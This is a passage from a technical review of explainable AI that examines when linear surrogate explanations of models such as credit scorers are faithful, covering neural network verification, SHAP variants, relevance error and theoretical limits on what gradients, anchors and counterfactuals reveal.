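Certifying a surrogate takes one more step. The upper function minus the surrogate is linear, so it is largest at a corner of the box, which is easy to find. If the difference is 0.2 + 0.1u₁ − 0.3u₂, where u₁ and u₂ run from −1 to 1, its maximum is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the network is never more than 0.6 above the surrogate. The same calculation with the lower function bounds how far the network can fall below the surrogate. The larger of the two results is a proved bound on the worst-case error.

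The bound may still be much larger than the true error, because each uncertain unit adds slack. A verifier can reduce the slack by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines. It can also split the problem into two cases, one with an uncertain unit on and one with it off, since the unit is linear in each. Repeated splitting eventually gives an exact answer for a ReLU network, but 50 uncertain units could require 2^50 cases.

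### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools have converged on this combination of linear bounds and splitting. The winner, α,β-CROWN, correctly answered 2,575 problems in the main track, proving that a property held in 1,493 and finding counterexamples in 1,082.

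One of the benchmarks, LinearizeNN, tests almost exactly what matters for a piecewise linear explanation. It uses an aircraft taxiing controller with a piecewise linear surrogate, and the verifier must show that on each piece the network stays within a stated margin of the linear function. The network has about 203,000 weights but only four inputs.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights, but size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, and some of the problems for that network let only a single pixel change. In another benchmark, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. An explanation that held only over such a small region would be of little use to a reader. One benchmark consisted of two image-classifying transformers with at most 76,000 weights and three layers. Their designers kept them small to ease verification, and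 they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with a billion weights is more than 10,000 times as large. Another benchmark, whose networks had between 500,000 and 68 million weights, also included a transformer, but only five inputs could vary.

The competition also shows the difference between searching for violations of a property and proving that there are none. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the network's outputs without using its weights and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. In the main track it gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave none. Even proofs need some care, because rounding differs between machines. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not another, so a certified error bound should leave a small margin.

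### Why exact verification is hard

Checking a surrogate's worst-case error is computationally hard even for very narrow networks, and faster hardware will not remove that obstacle. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that for ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four units in each layer, deciding whether the output always stays within 1/8 of zero is coNP-complete. This is the same as deciding whether a surrogate that always outputs zero has a worst-case error of at most 1/8. A single counterexample proves that the answer is no, but unless P equals NP, no efficient method can settle the question for every such network.

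A function of one input can be hard to check even though it is easy to plot, because these narrow networks can be deep, and depth can produce exponentially many linear pieces, as Yarotsky's repeated tents do. A plot with a million points could miss almost all of them. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) finds similar hardness for common smooth units when a network six units wide runs repeatedly on its own output. Verification remains hard even if the verifier has some leeway in borderline cases.

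When a network has several inputs, the difficulty of checking it also depends on how many there are. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that no exact method that works for every network can scale with this number essentially better than simple enumeration of cases. These are worst-case results, and α,β-CROWN's record shows that many networks of practical interest are easier. No one has identified a natural property of trained networks that would explain why.

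Developers can instead choose a model that is easier to verify. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies models that add up the outputs of several small networks, each using only a few features. A verifier can bound each network separately and combine the results. *Verified SHAP* (2026) applies bound propagation to general networks to prove upper and lower limits on the values that SHAP is meant to estimate. These limits certify the explanation's numbers but do not define a region where a linear surrogate is accurate.

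### Comparing the three kinds of access

The table compares what each check can establish. The first three work for any model, because they use only its outputs.

| Access and method | What a successful check establishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations at random applicants | An estimate of how many explanations often disagree with the model on real data | Roughly in proportion to 1/λ applicants |
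| Free queries, trust region | The search would probably have found any failure that fills a share F of the tested region | About 3/F queries for a 5% risk of a miss |
| Free queries, guarantee box | At least 99% of the box's volume is within the tolerance, with 99% confidence | 459 queries to test one given box, and often tens of thousands to find a large one |
| Weights, bound propagation | The worst-case error over every point in the box is below a proved limit | Low for loose bounds, but possibly exponential for exact ones |

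Only the last method covers every point, and it needs a network whose operations the verifier supports. The other three can miss a small group, so only the last could protect an applicant with an unusual combination of features. For a large language model, none of the four is likely to give a useful guarantee over a region that contains many real inputs.

The methods work best together. A lender with a small network could use its weights to certify that an explanation holds within a box around one applicant, then count how many of 5,000 other applicants fall inside that box. If 400 did, the explanation would be accurate for a group that an outsider could also examine. If none did, the lender could be 95% confident that the box contains at most 0.06% of applicants, so the certificate would be valid but useful to almost no one else.

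## Does a close approximation give the model's reasons?

A certificate for a box around an applicant bounds the gap between the surrogate's score and the model's. The surrogate's weights can still be wrong when the scores match closely, and a refused applicant will look mainly at the weights, which are supposed to show what lowered the score and what would raise it.

### A small error with the wrong slope

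Suppose that a lender's model is linear except for a tiny ripple:

f(x₁, x₂) = 10x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.01·sin(2000x₁)

The surrogate 10x₁ − 3x₂ is never off by more than 0.01 points. But the model's slope with respect to income is 10 + 20·cos(2000x₁), which swings between −10 and 30 points per $10,000. The slope is negative at a third of all incomes, so a gradient-based explanation would imply that earning more lowers those applicants' scores.

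Adding ε·sin(kx) to a linear function changes the output by at most ε but changes the slope by up to εk. Since k can be as large as we like, a bound on the output error alone does not bound the error in the slope.

The surrogate is arguably the better explanation here. For a raise of $1,000, it predicts a gain of 1 point, and the true gain is between 0.98 and 1.02. The gradient at some incomes would predict a loss of 1 point. The ripple repeats about every $31, and even where the slope is most negative, it turns positive again within about $5. The gradient is the exact rate of change at one income, but people rarely ask what an extra dollar would do to their score.

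A small output error is enough for the surrogate to describe the effect of larger input changes accurately. If the surrogate is within ε of the model at two inputs, it predicts the difference between their scores to within 2ε. Over a distance h, its average rate of change is therefore within 2ε/h of the model's, however the model behaves in between, even if it jumps. For example, a model that adds 0.01 points for each full $10 of income has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but 10 points per $10,000 describes it well.

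### When a small error does fix the weights

The ripple can change the slope so much only because it bends sharply. If a curvature bound β rules out such bends, a small error limits how wrong the weights can be.

Let e be the gap f − g between the model and a linear surrogate, and suppose that e stays between −ε and ε throughout a neighbourhood of the input x. Let s be the length of the difference between the model's gradient at x and the surrogate's weights. From x, move a distance t in the direction in which e rises fastest. The gap starts to rise at a rate of s, and that rate can fall by at most β for each unit of distance, so the gap rises by at least st − βt²/2. Moving the same distance the opposite way lowers it by at least as much. The gaps at the two end points therefore differ by at least 2st − βt². They also differ by at most 2ε, so

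s ≤ ε/t + βt/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2ε/β), which gives

s ≤ √(2βε)

No weight can be off by more than s, so the same limit applies to each weight. Edmund Landau published inequalities of this kind for functions of one input in 1913. For the rippled model, β is 40,000 and the limit is about 28 points per $10,000, while the true maximum is 20. A ripple made of parabolic arcs that bend alternately up and down would reach the limit exactly.

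The proof works only if the neighbourhood extends at least √(2ε/β) in every direction. In a smaller one, even a useless surrogate can have a small error. In the original credit model, a surrogate that returned 58 for everyone with a debt of $2,000 and an income within $100 of $40,000 would be off by only about 0.12 points. But it would give income no weight, even though the model's gradient is 12 points per $10,000 of income.

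If the input lies at the edge of the neighbourhood, only points on one side of it are available to the proof, and the limit on the slope's error rises to 2√(βε). The credit model reaches this limit. For incomes from zero to $100,000, the best single line has an error of 12.5 points and a slope of 10 points per $10,000. The model's slope at an income of zero is 20, so the line's slope is off by 10. With β = 2 and ε = 12.5, the limit is also 2√25 = 10.

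Because of the square root, halving the limit on the weights' error requires cutting the output error to a quarter. For the logistic model with a weight vector of length 4, β is about 1.54. The model's steepest slope is 1, and an output error of 0.01 allows the weights to be off by up to 0.18. For the ten-layer network with a calculated curvature bound of 523,776, guaranteeing the weights to within 0.1 would require an output error below 0.00000001.

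ε must also be the worst-case error, whereas most published fidelity scores are averages. And for ReLU networks and decision trees there is no β at all, so only the weaker statement about changes over a distance h applies.

### When two inputs are always equal

Suppose the model is exactly 10x₁ − 3x₂, without the ripple, and the lender records each income twice. The applicant declares x₁ on a form, and the tax office reports x₃. The two are equal in every file. The model uses x₁ and not x₃, but the surrogate 10x₃ − 3x₂ matches its output exactly for every applicant so far.

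Like the surrogate based on rent, this one fails when the two inputs change separately. If an applicant corrects the figure on the form from $40,000 to $50,000 and the tax office's figure stays the same, the model's score rises by 10 points but the surrogate's doesn't change.

The bound just proved does not apply here, since its proof requires a small error in every direction around the applicant, and the files cover only the direction in which both incomes change together. If it did apply, the weights would be exactly right, because β is zero for a linear model and the measured error is also zero. The surrogate is correct in the direction the files cover, but the data determine only the sum of the two income weights, which must be 10. Weights of 5 and 5 fit perfectly, and so do 110 and −100. A ridge penalty would choose weights close to 5 and 5, because equal weights have the smallest sum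 of squares for a given total.

Inputs that are highly correlated but not identical cause almost the same problem. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, a linear function of one reproduces the other with an R² of 0.98. A surrogate could therefore closely match the model on real data without using the input that the model uses.

LIME's default sampler varies each input separately, so its explanations can distinguish the effect of declared income from that of reported income. This requires made-up applicants whose two incomes differ, and the training data contained no such applicants. Methods that fit explanations to real records avoid this problem but can't identify which income the model uses.

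The choice of sample also affects the weights in less extreme cases, as Burger found by comparing real census records with shuffled ones. Burger argues that neither set of weights is necessarily wrong, because a linear fit to a curved model describes different aspects of it depending on the inputs used. This is a fair defence for a curved model, but not for the two-income example, where the model ignores one of the incomes.

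### Models that agree on answers but not on inputs

Similarly, researchers often study an open language model as a stand-in for a closed one they can't see inside, and hope the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They gave the models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes". Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the answer changed.

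For the typical pair of models, the strength of one model's answers explained 72% of the variation in the strength of the other's. The effects of deleting sentences on one model explained 45% of the variation in the effects on the other. Even for two closely related Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the share explained fell from 96% for answer strength to 83% for deletion effects.

Part of the difference arises because the models mostly agree on which questions deserve a "yes". For one pair, agreement on the answers was 66% overall, but when Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer, it was only 42% for true and 35% for false. Separating the questions also narrowed the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on inputs, and the gap could even reverse when both models were right. The overall comparison therefore overstates how much better the models match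 on answers than on inputs. But a 45% match on the effects of deletions is still low for someone who wants to use one model to explain another.

### Faithful to the model or to the data?

Whether the tax office's figure deserves any credit depends on what the explanation is for. As Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, SHAP has two versions that answer this differently. Both divide a score among the inputs by revealing them one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the expected score changes. They differ in what they assume about the inputs not yet revealed:

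- The observational version averages over people who share the values already revealed. Learning the tax office's figure then reveals the declared income too.
- The interventional version fills in the remaining inputs independently of the ones already revealed, so learning the tax office's figure changes nothing.

Suppose the average income is $60,000 and the applicant earns $40,000, which lowers their score by 20 points. The interventional version assigns all 20 points to the declared income, while the observational version assigns 10 to each figure.

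Chen and colleagues observed the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. The observational version still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with the inputs the model used.

Two tasks were used to show when each version is preferable. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and each borrower could reset up to ten features to the average, in the order that the explanation ranked them. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more. This was inevitable because the model's log-odds were linear, and a feature's interventional value is exactly the amount by which resetting it changes the log-odds. The test therefore shows what the interventional values mean, but isn't independent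 evidence in their favour.

In the other task, they simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes, then tried to recover those 40 from a trained model. Here the observational ranking found more of them. The model had picked a few genes from each correlated group, somewhat arbitrarily, and the ranking corrected for that by spreading credit across the group. This is more useful to a biologist, who wants to know which genes affect the response rather than which ones a particular model used.

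The observational version can also help detect discrimination. If a lender removes a protected characteristic but keeps inputs correlated with it, this version still attributes part of the prediction to the characteristic. The interventional version attributes none to it, which is correct about the model's inputs but may falsely reassure people. Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend being true to the model for most explanations of AI. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the same when the aim is to explain the model, but warns that the interventional version evaluates the model at inputs far from its training data.

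### A surrogate that misses what the model does well

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate can match a network closely and still predict real outcomes poorly. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a neural network had an R² of 0.87 against the true costs, and a linear model trained directly on those costs had 0.78. A linear surrogate trained to copy the network matched its outputs with an R² of 0.92, but the surrogate's R² against the true costs was 0.67.

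The surrogate was therefore worse than an ordinary linear model fitted without the network. Both lacked the curved part of the network's function, which gave the network its advantage, but the surrogate also copied the network's mistakes. If all the fits were exact and used the same data, these figures would mean that adding a linear function to its output could remove most of the network's error.

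In another test, Eshbaugh trained a network on only the middle 80% of the income range to predict house prices in California. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top 10% of incomes, but its typical error against true prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 lower in the top range.

These results concern faithfulness to the data rather than to the model, since a good surrogate also copies the model's mistakes. Reading the surrogate's weights as facts about insurance or housing can therefore mislead. The results also matter to a developer who wants to know why the network beats a linear model, because the surrogate leaves out the 8% of the network's variation that explains the difference.

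### Fidelity on average and relevance to the applicant

Even if the goal is only to explain the model, average fidelity may measure the wrong thing. Suppose an explanation attributes a loan approval to an income of at least $65,000 and a low debt ratio. The applicant will probably conclude that other people who meet both conditions also get loans. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use the relevance error to measure how often that conclusion is wrong. If the model refuses 2% of the people who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02.

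Their definition also covers linear explanations. All inputs are yes-or-no features, coded as +1 and −1, and the model's output lies between −1 and 1. The two errors are

fidelity error = average of ¼(g(z) − f(z))² over the whole neighbourhood

relevance error = average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over neighbours with g(z) = g(x)

The fidelity error measures how much the surrogate's outputs differ from the model's across all nearby points. The relevance error measures how much the model's output for the applicant differs from its outputs for neighbours whom the surrogate treats as identical to the applicant. When all outputs are +1 or −1, the factor of ¼ makes each error equal to the share of mismatches.

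Minimising the relevance error directly is intractable for neural networks in general, but a lemma limits it in terms of the fidelity error. It requires the explanation to be anchored, meaning that the surrogate equals the model at x itself, and to use at most k features. Each feature of a neighbour keeps the applicant's value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so a larger σ gives a tighter neighbourhood. Then

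relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

The proof uses the neighbours with g(z) = g(x). Anchoring gives g(z) = f(x) for them, so the relevance error is the fidelity error among those neighbours. The error within a group is at most the overall error divided by the group's share. This group of neighbours includes everyone who matches the applicant on all k features, and the share of those who match is at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k).

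With five features, the factor is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. The lemma holds in one direction only, since a highly relevant explanation can still have a large fidelity error. It may be wrong about neighbours who differ from the applicant on the features it includes.

Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with their own methods, which enforce anchoring, on neural networks trained on 16 datasets. They explained ten inputs from each dataset, with five features per explanation and σ = 1. The table shows average errors on new samples for four of the datasets. The anchored explanations in it come from their exact solver.

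| Dataset | Fidelity error, anchored | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Cancer drug response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME had the lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets, but it had the higher relevance error on 15 and tied on the other. Its explanations were never anchored, and in seven of the 80 classification tasks, the surrogate's score at the input differed from the model's by more than 1, on a scale where the two classes are 2 apart. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, LIME had a higher relevance error even with 100,000 samples than their methods had with 100.

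With only ten inputs per dataset, the individual figures are imprecise, although their direction is consistent. The neighbours are also artificial, which is a more serious limitation. The method splits income into brackets, gives each bracket its own yes-or-no feature and flips these features independently, so a neighbour can be in two income brackets at once. The relevance error also depends little on the weights. Unless some weights cancel, the group of neighbours with g(z) = g(x) depends only on which features the explanation names, so doubling one weight or reversing its sign would not change the relevance error.

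### Rival definitions of faithfulness

Much of the disagreement over whether a surrogate is faithful arises because people define faithfulness differently. The table applies five definitions to the surrogates from the ripple and duplicate-income examples.

| The explanation is faithful if… | Surrogate without the ripple | Surrogate that uses the tax office's figure |
|---|---|---|
| its scores match the model's on real applicants | Yes, within 0.01 | Yes |
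| real applicants with equal surrogate scores have nearly equal model scores | Yes, within 0.02 | Yes |
| its weights equal the model's gradient | No | No |
| it predicts what happens when one input changes by a realistic amount | Yes, within 0.02 | No |
| it describes the calculation that the model performs | No, it omits the ripple | No |

**Good approximation is enough.** *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness as approximation performance when an explanation can simulate the model's output. This is also common practice, and *Unifying VXAI* lists 34 works, going back to 1995, in its entry for comparing a surrogate's outputs with the model's. The best argument for this view is that a model is a function, and only its outputs affect an applicant. If a surrogate predicts the score accurately for every input that someone might ask about, including inputs changed one at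 a time, we can use it to answer every question about what would have raised the score. Leaving out the ripple then doesn't matter, because no applicant could notice it. But this argument requires accuracy on every such input, which a low average error on past applicants doesn't guarantee, as the two incomes show.

**Changing the inputs should have the predicted effect.** For explanations that only rank or weight the inputs, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* reports that most definitions involve changing the inputs and measuring how the output responds. Some check that inputs labelled unimportant have no effect. This approach identifies which income the model uses, and it suits a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. The main objection is that some changes are impossible. If the lender stored one income in dollars and again in cents, no applicant could change one without the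 other. Which of the two the model used would then be a fact about the software and of no interest to the applicant.

**An explanation should support the conclusions a reader draws from it.** *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two tests that apply to explanations of any form. For example, a classifier might label a landscape photo as savannah, with the explanation "contains a zebra".

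- Consistency is the probability that another photo given the same explanation also gets the same label.
- Sufficiency is the probability that another photo containing a zebra gets the same label, even if its own explanation is different, such as "contains a baobab tree".

These tests need only a sample of inputs with their labels and explanations. Sufficiency tests what most readers would assume from an explanation. For a surrogate decision tree, the two scores are equal and measure how well the tree approximates the model. If the model approves 90% of the applicants in a leaf, two random applicants from that leaf get the same decision 82% of the time.

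The tests are harder to apply to linear explanations. In the credit model, everyone with an income of $40,000 has the same gradient, but applicants with a debt of $2,000 are approved and those with a debt of $10,000 are refused. The gradient alone is therefore an inconsistent explanation, and Dasgupta and colleagues note that it must also include the function's constant. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its values add up to the model's output minus a fixed number. But this is true of both the observational and the interventional versions, and only one of them gives the tax office's figure a nonzero value.

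Sufficiency can be measured only if we know which other inputs an explanation applies to. *DISCRET* (2024), which explains estimates of treatment effects, therefore reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules. Even when the region is stated, an accurate linear explanation can have low sufficiency. The surrogate built from the gradient at $40,000 is within one point of the credit model for incomes from $30,000 to $50,000 and any debt up to $10,000. If applicants are spread evenly over that region, the model approves about 46% of them, so the explanation of an approval has a sufficiency of 0.46, even though the surrogate does not predict approval for everyone in the region. The relevance error avoids this problem by comparing only people with the same surrogate score. In this region, everyone with a surrogate score of 58 has a model score between 57 and 58 and gets the loan.

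Both scores also depend on which inputs are in the sample. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided census records into two populations and compared four methods, the rule-based method Anchors was the most consistent in one population and SHAP was the most consistent in the other. If every input has a unique explanation, no finite sample can distinguish perfect scores from scores of 0.5. An explanation that repeats the entire input is perfectly consistent and sufficient by definition, even though it is uninformative.

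**The explanation should describe the model's actual calculation.** This is the strictest definition, and the closest to Jacovi and Goldberg's. The income part of the credit model, 20x₁ − x₁², always equals 100 − (10 − x₁)². One program could compute the first formula, and another could square 10 − x₁, the applicant's shortfall from $100,000, and subtract the result from 100. No test of inputs and outputs could tell the programs apart. An applicant has no reason to care which one the lender runs, but an engineer who edits the program does, because similar edits can have different effects. Changing the 10 in (10 − x₁)² to a 12 would lower the score at an income of zero by 44 points, while changing the 20 in the first program would leave that score the same.

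Looking inside a model does not automatically reveal how it calculates its answers. In the experiments by Chlenski and colleagues, the open models had similar attention patterns, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of the text. In the typical pair, one model's pattern explained 90% of the variation in the other's pattern, but only about 0.5% of the variation in how the other's answers changed when sentences were deleted. Testing a claim about the calculation requires an experiment on the model itself, such as replacing one of its internal parts and checking whether the output changes as it should if the claim is true.

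## What can a reader infer about the model from a linear explanation?

Most people who receive an explanation cannot run the model, so they cannot test whether the explanation is faithful. They can only use it to guess how the model treats other inputs. An applicant who reads that each $10,000 of income adds 12 points will expect a raise to help. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* when an explanation justifies any such conclusion. Their answer depends on what the reader already knows about the model.

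### What makes an explanation informative

Let F be the class of models that the reader considers possible at the start, such as all linear functions. The reader learns the model's output for one applicant, x₀, and then receives the explanation. Each step removes some candidates:

F_predict = the models g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = the models in F_predict that also have the same explanation at x₀ as f

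Almost any explanation rules out a few candidate models, so Günther and colleagues require more than that. They call an explanation informative if, when n other applicants are drawn at random, there is a non-zero chance that F_predict allows some combination of outputs for them that F_explain does not. A method is fully uninformative for a class of models if this chance is zero for every model in the class, almost every applicant and every n. An earlier version of the paper compared the Rademacher complexities of F_predict and F_explain instead. Any explanation that passed that test also passes the current one, so the negative results are now stronger.

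Suppose a reader believes that the lender's model is linear. Infinitely many linear functions give a score of 58 to the applicant with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $2,000. Only one of them also has the gradient (12, −3), so the reader can use it to calculate everyone else's score. Those scores are guaranteed to be correct only if the model really is linear. The credit model is curved, so this reader's prediction for an income of $100,000 and the same debt would be 36 points too high.

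Suppose the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree with three levels. Every such tree has a gradient of zero at almost every input. A zero gradient does rule out trees with a threshold at exactly $40,000, but lowering that threshold by a tiny amount produces a tree that fits the explanation and gives the sampled applicants the same scores. The explanation therefore rules out some trees without being informative.

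An explanation that only repeated the applicant's score would match the model perfectly and add no information. An informative explanation can also mislead. If the lender reversed the sign of every weight, a reader who knew about the reversal could still rule out just as many models, but an applicant who didn't know would draw the wrong conclusions. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not identify what the information is or how to extract it. They regard being informative as necessary for a good explanation, but not sufficient.

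### Why a gradient alone can reveal nothing

Consider a rival to the credit model:

h(x₁, x₂) = 58 − 5(x₁ − 4) − 3(x₂ − 2) + 0.001·tanh(17,000(x₁ − 4))

The last term never exceeds 0.001 points, but its slope at an income of $40,000 is 17. The rival therefore has the same score and gradient as the credit model for this applicant. A raise of $10,000 adds 11 points under the credit model but subtracts almost 5 under the rival. A limit on how fast the score can change would not rule out the rival, because its income slope stays between −5 and 12.

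The general proof applies the same method to any model g that gives the first applicant the right score, and to any n other applicants. Almost surely, none of the others is identical to the first applicant, so a small enough ball around x₀ contains none of them. Changing g only inside this ball can give it the required gradient at x₀ without changing its outputs for the n others. Therefore, every combination of outputs that was possible before the explanation is still possible afterwards.

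Günther and colleagues prove in this way that gradients are fully uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. They remain so if the reader also knows that the gradient is continuous and never longer than some limit. In that case, the change to g must not be too steep. One that works is to add

(1/k)·tanh(k·v·(x − x₀))·φ(x)

where v is the required change in the gradient and φ falls smoothly from 1 at x₀ to 0 at the edge of the ball. In a small enough ball and for a large enough k, the new gradient is always close to a mixture of two gradients that are within the limit. The published proof uses a sine instead of tanh. This can break the limit, because a sine's slope is sometimes negative, but the theorem is still correct.

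Gradients are also fully uninformative for the class of all polynomials, since a polynomial of high enough degree can pass through any finite set of points with any gradient at x₀. The same is true for the class of linear functions with tiny wiggles (differentiable functions that stay within ε of some linear function).

The result for wiggles does not extend to every linear explanation. Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximation to the gradient, but a line fitted over a wide neighbourhood depends on much more than the gradient at one point. If the explainer fits a line by least squares to the model's scores at incomes spread evenly within $10,000 of the applicant's, wiggles of at most 0.01 points can change its slope by at most 0.015 points per $10,000. A reader who knew the neighbourhood and the size of the wiggles could predict the score at $100,000, for the same debt, to within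 about 0.11 points. If the reader knew only that the model was differentiable, the fitted line would be uninformative, because the model could bend between the sampled applicants in whatever way would produce that fit.

### What a curvature bound adds

Gradients become informative once the reader knows a limit on the gradient's length and a curvature bound β. The change near x₀ then cannot be confined to an arbitrarily small ball, because β limits how quickly the gradient can change. For example, the rival above has a curvature of more than 200,000, so a reader who knew that β was 2 could rule it out.

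The bound on the tangent's error shows how much such a reader learns. The table is for a reader who knows that L is 20.2 and β is 2, and it covers applicants with the same debt of $2,000.

| Income | Possible scores before the explanation | Possible scores after it | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 37.8 to 78.2 | 69 to 71 | 69 |
| $60,000 | 17.6 to 98.4 | 78 to 86 | 78 |
| $80,000 | −22.8 to 138.8 | 90 to 122 | 90 |

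With the explanation, the reader can be certain that all three applicants would reach the approval threshold of 50, which the reader could not tell for any of them before.

The theorem holds for any finite β, however large. Even with the huge bound calculated earlier for a ten-layer network, the gradient would still count as informative, although it would constrain the output tightly only in a tiny neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much information an explanation carries. For polynomials, knowing limits on the degree and the coefficients is enough to make the gradient informative, because together they imply a curvature bound on any bounded region.

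### Piecewise linear models

If the model is piecewise linear, what a reader can infer from a gradient depends on whether they know where the pieces are. In an appendix, Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative when the reader knows the region each piece covers and a limit on the size of the weights and constants. The score and gradient at x₀ then determine the linear function on the whole piece. If a lender's model had two pieces that met at an income of $50,000, a reader could use the score and gradient at $40,000 to calculate the score of every applicant with an income below $50,000. The reader would learn nothing about scores at higher incomes, because the model could jump at $50,000.

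Their proof does not cover unknown regions, but the argument about a small ball still applies there. A piecewise linear function can have any gradient on a tiny extra piece around x₀. Since ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function, the gradient at x₀ is uninformative when the network's size is unknown. A linear explanation of such a network should therefore state where the linear piece ends.

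### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues obtain similar results for three other kinds of explanation, including anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as an income above $65,000 and a low debt ratio, together with the share of matching inputs that get the same decision. A counterfactual is another input that gets a different decision.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
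|---|---|---|
| SHAP (interventional version) | Trees of any depth, and sums of one-input trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth, continuous functions and differentiable functions | Trees with a known maximum depth, and functions with a known L if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
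| Nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions and differentiable functions |

SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the applicant. If every input varies continuously, a random sample almost surely contains no one with exactly the same income or debt as the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore produce the required SHAP values without changing any sampled output. The theorem assumes continuous data, but real files contain categories and rounded incomes that many applicants share. SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid. It becomes uninformative again if two inputs are always equal, as when the lender records each income twice, because SHAP values then also depend on the model's outputs for combinations that never occur.

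A reader who knows the nearest counterfactual can infer that everyone closer to the applicant gets the same decision. In the credit example, the model approves everyone within 0.618 units of the applicant. Most software searches for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so it doesn't provide this guarantee.

### Is the definition too strict?

The result for anchors shows that the definition is strict. Suppose that, according to an anchor, the model approves 95% of the people who meet certain conditions. Most readers would find this useful, since a person chosen at random from that group has a 95% chance of approval. But under the definition, the anchor is uninformative if the model may be a tree of any depth. Any finite sample from the group could consist entirely of exceptions, so the anchor rules out no combination of decisions with certainty.

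Real models are also more limited than the theorems allow, because every trained network has finitely many weights and every tree has finitely many leaves. But knowing a model's size may not help the reader much. For trees with at most 20 levels, the proof that a counterfactual is informative uses a sample so complicated that a tree needs all of its 1,048,576 leaves to match it. The counterfactual needs one more leaf, so the tree must get at least one sampled point wrong. This makes the counterfactual informative, but it would not help an applicant.

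A trained model may still behave much more simply than its size permits. A bank seems unlikely to use a model whose decision reverses in a tiny region around one applicant. The closest thing to a published reply is *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), which comes from largely the same group. It accepts that such a model may be unlikely but answers that the user can't take this for granted. Its example is a random forest in which small changes to a counterfactual reverse the decision. This is a good reason for the bank to disclose how its model behaves, but it doesn't show that trained models are usually this erratic.

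Günther and colleagues prove that more explanations do not solve the problem for a reader who wants certainty. Gradients that are fully uninformative for one applicant remain so for any finite number of applicants, because one can change the rival model inside a separate small ball around each applicant. The same holds for their negative results on SHAP and counterfactuals, and for anchors that do not overlap. Overlapping anchors, however, can be informative together. For example, if the model approves 90% of a group and only 50% of a certain fifth of it, all the refusals must be in that fifth, so the model approves everyone else in the group.

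A reader who accepts a small risk of error can learn much more. Suppose the lender fixes its model and then draws 5,000 applicants at random, all with the same debt and with incomes spread evenly from zero to $100,000. If the income gradient is positive for every one of them, the reader can be 95% confident that it is zero or negative for at most 0.06% of incomes. If the reader also knows that L is 20.2, they can conclude with the same confidence that the score's falls add up to no more than about 0.12 points as income rises across the whole range. Yet in the theorem's terms, gradients are fully uninformative for this class. The results differ because the proof allows the rival to be chosen after it is known which applicants received explanations. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future research. Such conclusions would be harder to reach with many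 inputs, since few sampled applicants would lie near the path between any two people.

The statistical argument also fails if the lender chooses which explanations to release. But a reader who knows the model class can sometimes detect a false account. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a rule that approves people of one gender if they earn more than $50,000 and people of the other gender if they earn less. Explanations that showed this pattern could not come from a linear model, because a linear model gives income the same weight for everyone.

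### What a certified explanation adds

A reader who doesn't know the model's class can still learn from an explanation that comes with a guarantee. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable gradient explanation as the gradient together with a radius r and a limit δ on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They prove that such an explanation is informative even if the reader otherwise knows only that the gradient is continuous and has limited length. If the lender's explanation stated that δ was 2 within one unit of the applicant, the reader could place the score at $50,000 between 69 and 71, as in the table above, even if the model were arbitrarily complex further away.

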